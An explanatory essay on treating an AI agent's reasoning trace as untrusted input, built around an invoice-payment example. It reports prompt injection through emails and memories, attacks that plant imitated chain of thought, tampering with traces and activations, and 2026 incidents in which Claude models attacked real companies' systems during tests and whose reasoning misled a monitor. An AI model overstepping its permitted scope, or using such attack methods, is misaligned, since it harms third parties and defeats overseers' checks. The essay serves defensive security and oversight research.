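# Should a Model's Own Reasoning Be Treated as Untrusted Input?

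## What does it mean to treat a model's reasoning as untrusted input?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In it, they restate the task, try an approach, sometimes identify an error, and settle on what to do. An agent is a model run in a loop with access to tools such as an email account or a payment service. It reads, reasons, makes a tool call (a request that the surrounding software do something), reads the result and carries on.

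The model uses its reasoning trace to produce the next step, software that approves or blocks actions may use it too, and the people supervising the agent may read it to learn what the agent was doing. One design approach is to trust the trace no more than a web page or an email. This can seem strange, since the system's own model wrote the trace. The argument for it starts with how an agent assembles the text it works on.

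### The agent loop

Ordinary code, not the model, runs the loop. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls this code an orchestrator. It calls the model repeatedly and supplies new context, such as tool results, each time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes this loop as a series of messages. Each message has a role: system (from OpenAI), developer, user, assistant (text sampled from the model) or tool (output from a program). To use a tool, the model generates a message addressed to it. The tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the application calls the model again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. Some OpenAI models also generate a hidden chain of thought that guides their behaviour, but users and developers see at most a summary of it.

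Take an office agent with access to a company's email and payments. An employee asks it to pay this month's invoice from a known supplier. A short run might go like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the model the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and the employee's request.
2. The model makes a tool call to search the inbox. The tool returns an email containing an invoice for $420 and a line saying that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number.
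3. The model reasons that the invoice matches the request, that the supplier has moved to another bank, that the employee wants this invoice paid, and that payment to the new account is therefore approved.
4. The model makes a second tool call, proposing a payment of $420 to the new account.

Nobody approved the new account. The employee asked for a payment to a known supplier, the new account number came from an email, and the word "approved" first appears in the model's own text. The run looks the same whether the supplier changed banks or a thief put the number in the email.

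By step 4, the model's input is one sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the request, the email and the model's earlier reasoning. The application sets the role of each message, and the model has learned to take roles into account, but nothing forces it to. A role also doesn't guarantee authorship, since OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

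Other computer systems separate instructions from data more strictly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, cites databases, where a "prepared statement" keeps the command separate from whatever a visitor types into a form, and processors that refuse to execute memory marked as data. Language models have no such built-in separation. Developers can explicitly mark which text is instructions and which is data, but persistent attackers have consistently got around the markings. The paper conjectures that they always will when the model itself has to enforce the boundary.

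*Twin Agent* (2026), which proposes a design that divides an agent's work between two agents with different privileges, puts the situation in notation. At step *t* the agent's context is

*C*ₜ = (*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ)

where *T* is the trusted region (system prompts, trusted task specifications, verified facts about the environment), *U* is the untrusted region (retrieved documents, web content, tool outputs), and *I*ₜ is the history of the interaction, which includes the agent's reasoning and past actions. An undefended agent picks its action from all of it:

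*A*ₜ = π(*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ)

where π stands for whatever process turns a context into an action. The history has a slot of its own, outside both the trusted and the untrusted region. But the model wrote much of *I*ₜ after reading *U*. In the invoice run, the new account number sits only in *U* after step 2. After step 3 it can sit in *I*ₜ as well, now with the word "approved" beside it.

### How an outsider's words get into the model's own

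Prompt injection is the planting of text in material a model will read, to make the model follow an outsider's instructions. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Simon Willison, 2025) quotes a Google paper by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive, which explains that the model misreads data as instructions and carries out the attacker's commands with the user's authority. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the company's systems, only a way to put text where the agent will look, such as an email to an office agent. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), prompt injection ranks first on the security organisation OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. It adds that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a hand-made list of permitted items, neither of which gives a firm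 guarantee.

Everything the model writes depends on everything it has read, so a paraphrase, summary or plan can still serve the attacker's purpose after the email's original wording is gone. That wording may not have looked like a command either. "We have changed banks" is a statement, so a filter that searches incoming mail for instructions would probably let it through. The Google paper, as Willison quotes it, notes that each cycle of a reasoning loop gives malicious data another opportunity to hijack the agent, and that a "fact" summarised from a malicious document and stored in memory could affect later, unrelated sessions.

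*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar real attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. A document or website got malicious instructions into the app's "Memories", a store presumably meant for the user's own preferences. Once the instructions were stored, the attack no longer needed the document or website. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by displaying an invisible image whose web address contained the data.

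### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers use "trusted" more narrowly than ordinary English does, where trusting something means thinking well of it. They call a component trusted if the system's security depends on it, so that its failure can break the system's security rules. A component is trustworthy if it deserves that dependence. A flawed lock on a building's only door is trusted but not trustworthy. An honest passer-by may be trustworthy, but isn't trusted in this sense because the building's security doesn't depend on them. Treating a model's reasoning as untrusted therefore means deciding that the system's security will not depend on that text, even if the text is usually good.

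The trusted computing base is the set of components that a system's security depends on. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" responsible for enforcing a security policy, including hardware and firmware. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the policy, and the "reference monitor", which permits or rejects each action. A reference monitor is a kind of action check, which is any program, model or person that allows or blocks a proposed tool call before it runs. If a system also labels data to track where it came from, the labels and the machinery that handles them are part of the base too. Every relevant request has to go through the reference monitor, and designers try to keep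 the base small because all of it has to work.

The paper treats the model as outside the trusted part of the system and makes no assumptions about its behaviour, including about whether it has aims of its own. It compares this to the way an operating system's kernel must safely handle any request a hostile program sends. A well-behaved model leaves less for the other defences to stop, but security must not depend on good behaviour alone.

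If the model is outside the trusted computing base, so is what it writes. Suppose the company's payment software releases the $420 because a sentence in the trace describes the new account as approved. The company's security then depends on that sentence, so the sentence is trusted in the technical sense, even if the design documents list the model as untrusted.

Such text is usually classed as untrusted input, meaning data that a system may process but must not allow to authorise anything. In the safety guidance for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, Microsoft tells developers to treat the arguments a model chooses for a tool call as they would treat whatever a visitor types into a web application. The guidance gives system messages the highest trust and classes user, tool and assistant messages as untrusted, the last because an external system generated them. OpenAI's ranking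 of instructions is similar, except that it gives user messages some authority. Assistant and tool messages share the bottom tier, "No Authority", with quoted text. The ranking does not list hidden reasoning separately, but the assistant role covers text sampled from the model, so reasoning would seem to belong in that tier.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its model Claude should think and act, tells Claude to treat instructions in a shared email as information, not commands. When Claude directs other copies of itself as subagents, it should also treat what they send back as information. The document is less categorical about Claude's own reasoning, asking Claude to bear in mind that it may be corrupted by imperfect training or malicious people.

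Microsoft is addressing programmers, who can write code that rejects a bad argument whatever the model has concluded, while OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly addressing the model. A model is surely safer if it gives its own earlier text no authority, but the untrusted component is then enforcing the rule on itself, and OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Treating reasoning as untrusted input in the security sense requires a safeguard outside the model that still works when the model is wrong.

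### The readers of a trace

What it means to trust the trace depends on who is reading.

A model that trusts its own reasoning treats an earlier conclusion as settled in its next step. At step 4, the invoice agent no longer checks whether anyone approved the new account, because it concluded at step 3 that someone had. If it then updates the supplier's record, the mistake remains after the task ends. Anthropic warns that Claude may convince itself, through a series of plausible-looking steps, that some unusual action is justified, and that acting on such a conclusion can matter more than exploring it. Having the model criticise its own work is only a partial remedy. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* notes that less capable models write poor critiques, and that a secure system has to validate the critiques as well. In the invoice case, the critic would also be reading the same email.

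For the action check, trusting the trace means letting the agent's explanation count in favour of allowing the action. Many checks don't need that explanation. The Google paper gives the example of a policy engine, a program that intercepts each proposed action and applies fixed rules. It might block any purchase above $500 and ask the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. The $420 invoice would require confirmation, and the engine needs only the tool call to determine this. That rule would not detect the changed account, but Microsoft's advice to compare arguments with known-good values would catch it, because the payment tool would look up the supplier's accounts on file and not find the new one. Neither rule uses the reasoning, and some working systems, including the approval system in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, deliberately withhold the reasoning from the check.

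The reasoning can mislead a check that does read it, such as a second model asked whether the payment seems legitimate. It can also mislead a person. If the agent wrote the confirmation box's text, "Pay approved supplier invoice, $420", the employee who clicks "yes" is relying on the reasoning without having seen it.

The monitor is a model or person that reads the agent's record to find misbehaviour, during the run or long afterwards, and a human investigator does much the same after an incident. For them, trusting the trace means accepting it as a true account of why the agent acted. The Google paper calls for agents' actions and, where feasible, their planning to be open to inspection. Willison agrees emphatically, arguing that the more opaque a system is, the less likely anyone is to notice that an injection has subverted it. But *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in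 LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that traces increasingly serve as audit logs, and that an audit is unsound if the trace it relies on does not reflect the computation behind the action.

### Authority and evidence

The action check would be using the trace for permission, while the monitor uses it for information. A text's authority, meaning its power to permit or command an action, is separate from its value as evidence of what happened or what someone intends. For example, a bank should not pay out on the basis of a clerk's note saying "the director agreed to this", because the note is not the director's agreement, but an auditor would still want to see it.

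Authority has to come from someone who holds it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists authorised users, administrators and the application's developer as the holders, and says that outside content cannot widen the agent's permissions by itself. OpenAI's rules do let a user delegate some authority to a document, as when a programmer expects a coding agent to follow the instructions in a project's files. If the employee had written "pay it to whatever account the invoice gives", the email would have had some authority over the account number, and the employee would have taken the risk knowingly. In the run above, the employee delegated no such authority, and the model could not supply it by stating that the payment was approved.

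A false statement can still be good evidence. The word "approved" in step 3 misstates what the employee decided, but it shows an investigator where the run went wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, makes a related distinction between what influenced an action and what supports it. According to the survey, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, the supplier's email explains where the account number for the payment came from but gives no adequate reason to use it.

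Because authority and evidential value are separate properties, the stance can take a strong or a weak form. In the strong form, the trace has neither, so checks and monitors ignore it and work from the request, the tool calls, the tool results and their effects. The weak form also denies the trace authority but allows that it may be evidence, which readers weigh as they would a statement from a witness of unknown reliability. Under both forms, the model still uses its reasoning to guide its next step, which is the purpose of the reasoning, but the surrounding system must stay safe even if the model treats everything it has written as true.

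For the invoice, both forms require approval of the new account to come from somewhere other than the trace, such as the supplier's record or the employee. They differ when the trace contains something alarming, such as a remark that the account looks wrong but that mentioning it would slow things down. Under the weak form, a monitor may raise an alarm over that remark, and a check may even hold the payment because of it, since holding a payment doesn't require permission from the text. Under the strong form, the safeguards have to catch the payment from the unfamiliar account number alone, so a reassuring trace can't cause them to miss it.

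## What could be wrong with the reasoning: an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims?

There are three main reasons to distrust a trace. An outsider may have influenced it, the model may have made an honest mistake, or the model may be pursuing an aim its overseers don't share. Any of these can lead the invoice agent to the same wrong payment.

Suppose the new account belongs to another firm in the company's records, one with almost the same name as the supplier. In each version below, the agent pays that firm the $420 and writes in its trace that the account is approved.

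In the attack, the other firm is dishonest and sent the email about the change of banks, posing as the supplier. The run then goes as before. (A bolder attacker might try to pass off a whole passage as the model's own earlier reasoning.)

In the case of a mistake, everyone is honest and no email mentions banks. The agent looks up the supplier in the company's own records but reads the account number from the wrong row, then writes that the account is on file and therefore approved.

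In the last version, the model reads the right row and finds that the accounts department has put the supplier's account on hold, so the payment can't go through today. Training has made this model more likely to get tasks marked as done than to respect a hold. It uses the other firm's account, which has no hold on it, and writes "approved" despite having read about the hold on the supplier's account.

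*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, distinguishes a mistake from an aim by what the model knows. A model makes a mistake if it causes harm without realising it, and is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct.

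Others divide the risks differently. Anthropic counted four causes of dangerous actions when it designed Claude Code's approval system. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) groups prompt injection with poisoned training data, lists planted backdoors separately, and puts uncompromised models that still cause harm in another category. Poisoned data and backdoors let an outsider corrupt a trace even when every document the agent has read is genuine.

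### Planning for the worst the agent can do

A model's mistake and an attacker's injection can each make an agent do anything it could do in response to a user's prompt, according to a rule of thumb for architects in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*.

The argument is roughly that if an employee's request can lead the model to produce text naming an account and an amount, then randomness, an error or a planted instruction could lead it to produce the same text. The agent has the credentials to make the payment either way, and the payment service can't distinguish these cases because it receives only the text. An architect should therefore estimate the possible harm from the agent's tools and permissions, whatever users are likely to ask for.

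Microsoft mentions only mistakes and injections, but the argument applies equally to a model's own aims. It covers what is possible, not how likely each cause is. It is also more convincing for a single tool call than for a long sequence. A mistake can easily put the wrong account into one payment, but it is much less likely to produce the ten calls needed to invent a supplier, approve it and pay it. An attacker, or a model with its own aims, could choose those ten calls on purpose. Requiring several steps before money moves therefore protects a company better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

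The rule favours defences that work without knowing why a call is wrong. For the invoice, some common defences compare like this:

| Defence | Dishonest email | Misread record | Evaded hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment tool compares the account with the supplier's record | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| An employee approves each payment | Stops it if the employee notices | Stops it if the employee notices | Stops it if the employee notices |
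| A filter searches incoming email for planted instructions | May stop it | No effect | No effect |
| Integrity labels keep untrusted data from influencing payments | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| The company switches to a more capable model | May help | Helps | Doesn't help |

Approval by an employee looks good in the table, but Microsoft warns that it scales poorly and wears down people's vigilance.

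Integrity labels stop only the attack, because in the other two versions the agent has read nothing but the company's own records. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a chat channel has the same gap. It checks whether everyone in the channel may read the content only if the agent's context is untrusted. If the context is trusted, it allows the message outright, even if the agent has made a mistake.

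Confidentiality labels, on the other hand, can catch a mistake with no attacker involved. In Microsoft's example, an agent is answering Alex's email. It has read a preview of sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

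For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable models, gradual deployment, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and "shields" that verify an action's safety. Because a shield checks actions, it can also work against attackers and misaligned models, provided it doesn't rely on the model's own claims. Greater capability is a narrower remedy because, although a more capable model misreads fewer rows, it will also be better at getting round a hold if it is misaligned.

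### The Claude incidents of 2026

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. No outside attacker was involved. The false premise came from the developer's instructions, which an agent has more reason to trust than almost anything else it reads.

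Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company had found a fourth incident, called the first three closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The new assessment identified two faults: "biased reasoning", in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

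An experiment on an unreleased research model gives the clearest evidence that a sentence in the reasoning trace can have the same effect as an authorisation. In the original run, the model eventually recognised that it had reached a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed the run from that point many times, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of the replays. They then inserted a statement into its reasoning, without changing what it was permitted to do. The model always backed off when the statement described the situation as real, and never did when it described the internet as simulated. With a neutral insertion, it backed off in 14% of the replays.

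Claude Opus 4.7 relied on a different premise. Its reasoning described the target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it still engaged the target in about two thirds of replays. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an operator's note forbidding access cut it to zero.

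The case of Claude Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most, is harder to interpret. The model's reasoning clearly identified evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but it rarely did so correctly during the task.

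Correcting the premise didn't necessarily help either. When the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of realism increased how often it acknowledged that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It still went beyond the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Here the claim of a simulation may have been more of an excuse than a cause. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

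These incidents fall between a mistake and an aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, which counts against a hidden plan. But the errors tended to favour finishing the task, unlike a number misread from the wrong row. Such a learned bias could count as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, and Anthropic uses that word. Its investigators had full records and could replay the runs and examine the models' internal activity, yet they remained unsure how far Mythos 5's stated belief was genuine. An action check run just before a payment can't be expected to settle that.

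Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the incident records. The monitor flagged only about 1% of this model's actions because it treated the talk of a simulation as evidence that they were permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor would have caught the unreleased research model's incident, but probably only because that model had noted the harm in its reasoning.

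Integrity labels would not have marked the original premise as suspect, since it came from the people running the test. They could have marked the web pages the models read later, and a strict rule might then have blocked further actions. A barrier between the test and the internet would have been simpler, and it works whatever the model concludes about where it is. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

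### Distrust of the source and distrust of the model

Taint tracking marks text as untrusted based on its source. Under AI control, text is untrusted whatever its source, because the safeguards are meant to hold even if the model is working against its overseers. Shah and colleagues describe AI control as a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model. They treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider" and borrow measures such as access control from computer security.

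The two premises lead to different conclusions when the invoice agent has read only the company's own records. Taint tracking treats the agent's reasoning trace as clean, since no untrusted source has influenced it. AI control gives the same trace no authority, because the model that wrote it may itself be untrustworthy.

Taint tracking justifies distrusting a model's reasoning only after something untrusted has reached the model, so an agent working only with trusted material can work without interruption. Refusing authority to all reasoning requires a further assumption. That could be AI control's assumption about the model's aims, or Microsoft's milder assumption that a mistake can do whatever a prompt can.

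### Models as insider risks

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published in October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposed that companies treat advanced models as they treat insider risks. The essay argues that models are not necessarily malicious, but that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. The controls on what a model can access and do must therefore sit outside the model. No model should be solely responsible for verifying its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop one mid-task.

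Nadella's position is close to the weak form of the stance. In the essay, Nadella calls access to a model's chain of thought non-negotiable but says the chain of thought isn't dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make models' outputs consistently faithful. Nadella wants companies to be able to reproduce how an outcome came about without relying on the model's account, and warns that using one model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes". That is roughly what happened when Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor.

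Official US definitions of insider risk cover more than disloyal employees. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that the government's definition includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", including through carelessness. Anyone who has authorised access and does damage with it can qualify. By the same logic, the invoice agent would be an insider risk to its company in all three versions of the payment. The memorandum recommends testing models adversarially in the settings where the government uses them and monitoring them continuously. It also cautions that misbehaviour in such tests doesn't necessarily mean a model will misbehave in deployment.

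A model resembles an employee more in its access than in its motives. Employers rely partly on an employee's record, reputation and fear of dismissal, and it is unclear what would replace these for a model. A fault in one model can also appear in every agent that runs on it, whereas a company's employees rarely all make the same error at once.

### If most failures are mistakes

A company that assumes hostility will hold more payments for review, and each hold delays a supplier and takes up an employee's time. If most failures are mistakes, much of that effort guards against a rare threat.

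*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives this objection some support. The study divides a model's errors on a task into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It then measures

error-incoherence = error due to variance ÷ total error

An agent that paid the same wrong firm in all of a hundred attempts would score near zero for incoherence, while one that sometimes paid the right firm and otherwise paid various wrong ones would score much higher. Across all the tasks and frontier models in the study, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The study predicts that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

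That doesn't mean most failures are simple slips. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. A consistent error also doesn't imply hostility. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes an AI agent that is told to clear a backlog of insurance claims and denies them all. If it did so every time, the error would count as bias, even though the agent had only followed its instructions too literally. The measure also doesn't account for how much damage a failure does, which matters because an attacker or a misaligned model can target the largest payment.

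How much the objection matters depends on the defence. Comparing an account with the supplier's record takes the same work whichever cause the designer suspects, and it doesn't delay payments to accounts already on file. Assuming hostility does more harm when it leads a designer to give up easy remedies that need the model's cooperation, such as asking it to check its own work.

Anthropic's findings suggest that asking a model follow-up questions sometimes helps. When Opus 4.7 claimed to be authorised, researchers asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, and it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 responded less well. When it admitted some possibility of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. A company could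 still easily put such questions to its invoice agent, as long as a reassuring answer isn't enough to release the payment.

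## Can a model tell its own reasoning from text that someone else wrote?

Asking a model to defend its reasoning, as Anthropic's researchers did with Opus 4.7, assumes that the model can distinguish that reasoning from the rest of its context. The application wraps each message in role tags that show its source. If the model reliably used these tags to identify sources, it would never mistake an email for its own reasoning, however the sender wrote it.

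### How a model recognises its own reasoning

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models actually rely on the tags. They looked at activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the role of the text from those numbers.

Ye and colleagues trained a probe on passages of web text, with five versions of each passage wrapped in system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool tags. Because the words were the same in all five versions, any difference in the activations came from the tags, and the probe could learn only that difference. Training on ordinary conversations would not have settled the question, because text inside user tags also sounds like a user and text inside reasoning tags sounds like reasoning, so a probe could score well just by learning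 the style.

For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the probe gives a probability for each of the five roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for reasoning the token's "CoTness", after "chain of thought":

CoTness(*t*) = P(reasoning | *h*ₜ)

They define "Userness" and "Toolness" the same way. A CoTness of 85% means that, by the probe's measure, the token's activations closely resemble those of text inside reasoning tags.

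They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and changed nothing but the tags:

| Tags around the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's messages averaged 3% and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could evidently separate the roles. But removing the tags or labelling the whole conversation as the user's made almost no difference to the reasoning's score. Even when everything was labelled as the user's, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%. The model's internal representation followed the text's style rather than its label, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

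Those figures come from one conversation with one model. In a broader test, Ye and colleagues used 200 real conversations and four open models, and examined users' messages instead of reasoning. When they moved the messages into tool tags, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never passed 20%. Similarly, when an office agent opens an email that reads like a request from a colleague, the model may represent it much as it would represent the employee's own request, even though the tag marks the email as tool output.

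The confusion also affects behaviour. Ye and colleagues placed imitations of a model's reasoning in user messages and web pages, and tested them on six OpenAI models from 2025. These models almost always refused the same harmful requests when the imitation was absent. They treated the imitation as a conclusion they had already reached, and the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. The success rate was 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models and more than 80% for the rest. In a separate test, an agent with access to a private file had to summarise a web page. Ordinary injections got most of the models to send the file to an outsider in at most 2% of attempts. Imitated reasoning raised this to between 56% and 70%.

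The models don't seem to have weighed the imitated argument at all. Obviously absurd reasons worked in 60% of attempts, and plausible ones in 63%. But when another model reworded the text to remove the target model's characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The imitation's average CoTness also fell, from 79% to 29%. The models' genuine reasoning averaged 68%.

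Rewording might have changed something besides the style, such as how forceful the text sounded. Still, CoTness also predicted success across 626 attempts. The success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest scores to 90% in the group with the highest, as one would expect if the confusion caused the success. It is less clear how far the finding extends to the largest current models, because Ye and colleagues probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and developers may have trained newer models to resist this trick.

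In the original invoice run, the attacker's email supplied an account number and the model wrote the word "approved" itself. By imitating the model's reasoning, the attacker could try to supply that word too. If this worked, the model would mistake the email's text for its own reasoning, but the orchestrator would still have the email recorded as tool output because it set that tag itself.

### Edited traces

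Someone with access to a trace could also change reasoning that the model wrote itself. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such changes. They were mainly interested in research method, because scientists often edit a trace to see whether the answer changes, and a model that spotted the edit might behave differently because of it. If models don't notice edits, that helps these experiments but is bad for security.

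They studied four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large version of Qwen3. The models received questions from science, the humanities and competition mathematics, each with a reasoning trace already filled in. The study used six kinds of edit:

- inserting one irrelevant step
- removing one step
- deleting the last half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole of the reasoning supplied to the model
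- replacing the trace with another model's reasoning on the same problem

In the main tests, half of the reasoning traces contained an edit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. When Napa and colleagues told them that someone had access to their reasoning and might have changed it, accuracy was still usually only a little above 50%, and often the difference was too small to be meaningful. Most models couldn't reliably tell that half of a trace was missing, at least on two of the three sets of questions. They were no better at spotting changes while continuing an unfinished trace than when judging a finished one.

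Napa and colleagues also repeated the test with reasoning that a different model had written. On the main set of questions, none of the four models was significantly better at spotting changes to its own reasoning than to the other model's. This suggests that the models were looking for anything odd rather than recognising a familiar way of thinking. The result fits with role confusion, in which a good imitation of reasoning scored higher than real reasoning.

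An inserted step was easier to spot when it was irrelevant, in this case a sentence about the Amazon rainforest whatever the question. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a step had been inserted and asked them to find it, accuracy ranged from 42.5% for GPT-OSS to 89.5% for Qwen, compared with the low single digits for a removed or paraphrased step. The researchers also inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the step before. The models' accuracy at judging whether a trace contained an edit then fell below 50%.

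Anyone tampering with the invoice agent's trace would have no reason to mention the rainforest. They could insert "The new account is on file", which is relevant to the task and sounds like the rest of the reasoning. Napa and colleagues cite an earlier, informal study that is slightly reassuring. It found that models detected edits more often if the edits contradicted instructions or affected a decision, and a false statement about an account would at least affect a decision. But exam questions are quite different from office work, and neither study shows how an agent would perform over a long task with many documents.

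The results don't include closed frontier models because their interfaces don't let customers supply the model's reasoning. Napa and colleagues suspect that those models would be the best at noticing edits, and say that new models could overturn some of their conclusions. The same interface restriction is also a modest defence, because it prevents customers from supplying false reasoning.

### False beliefs about the request

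A trace can also go wrong without anyone editing its text. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered models' activations so that the models misread their own task.

Ou first recorded a model's internal state as it prepared to write a haiku about one topic, such as a quark. Then, while the model was reading a request for a haiku about something else, such as a cellphone, Ou added the recorded pattern to its activations:

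*h* ← *h* + *v*

Here *h* is the model's activations for the last few tokens of the prompt, at a chosen range of layers, and *v* is the part of the recorded state specific to quarks. The model then ran without further interference. The prompt never mentioned quarks.

Ou tried eight pairs of topics on each of six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In 47 of the 48 combinations, the model named the planted topic when Ou asked it to quote its request word for word. The four models whose poems Ou could score reliably wrote 95 of 96 poems about the planted topic.

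Warnings hardly helped. Ou tried a vague remark that something was off, an instruction to reread the request, and a sentence that named the true topic. Under each warning, only 3% or 4% of the poems were about the true topic alone, although some covered both topics. Even when a model quoted its request with something close to the true topic, its poem usually didn't match. Ou also used the same internal route to plant a prompt to self-check in one model, but this never brought back the true topic in 24 attempts.

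Psychologists use "confabulation" for a fluent, sincere but false explanation that a person gives for something they can't account for. Ou found something like it in the models' traces. In the smallest Qwen-based model, 46% of the traces after the explicit warning and 8% after the vague one contained an invented story about the user, for example that the user had asked for one topic and then corrected themselves. In most of the other traces, the model just asserted the planted topic.

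A monitor reading one of these traces would find competent reasoning about the wrong task, and could catch the error only by comparing the result with the original request. The model's internals are also hard to interpret. Ou found that removing the altered models' attention to the true topic had no effect on the poem, even though that attention was two to three times as high as in unaltered models.

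This kind of tampering requires access to the model's activations, which an insider or an intruder on the provider's servers might have, but someone who can only send emails doesn't. When Ou put the false request in plain text instead, a warning did correct the model, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary prompt injection. The models were also small, and Ou leaves open whether frontier models with some training in reporting their internal states would notice the tampering. Other researchers have found that such models can sometimes detect a planted concept. Ou argues that this is easier than noticing a change in their understanding of the task, because that change leaves them no sound understanding to compare it with.

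If someone did this to the invoice agent, it might insist that the employee had asked it to pay a different firm, and misquote the request when challenged. A payment tool with its own copy of the request could check the payment against that copy instead of relying on the agent's account.

### What developers tell models about their own text

OpenAI and Anthropic both give their models guidance on how far to trust their own earlier text, but they approach it differently.

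In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI gave assistant messages no authority, as described earlier. It told the model to look for instructions in the Spec itself and in the plain text of system, developer and user messages. It also told the model not to let lower-ranked content, "including its own previous messages", affect how it interprets higher-ranked principles. An agent that has convinced itself that an exception applies shouldn't be able to use that reasoning to reinterpret the rule.

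OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. The lowest tier therefore presumably still includes the model's own messages, though the wording around it may have changed. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This treats stored text as evidence of someone's intentions rather than as an instruction.

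One of the additions Mowshowitz quotes applies to OpenAI's models but is relevant to the Claude incidents. It requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation or shows signs of being one. The rule applies whatever the model has concluded, so the model doesn't have to work out whether its belief that it is in a simulation is sound.

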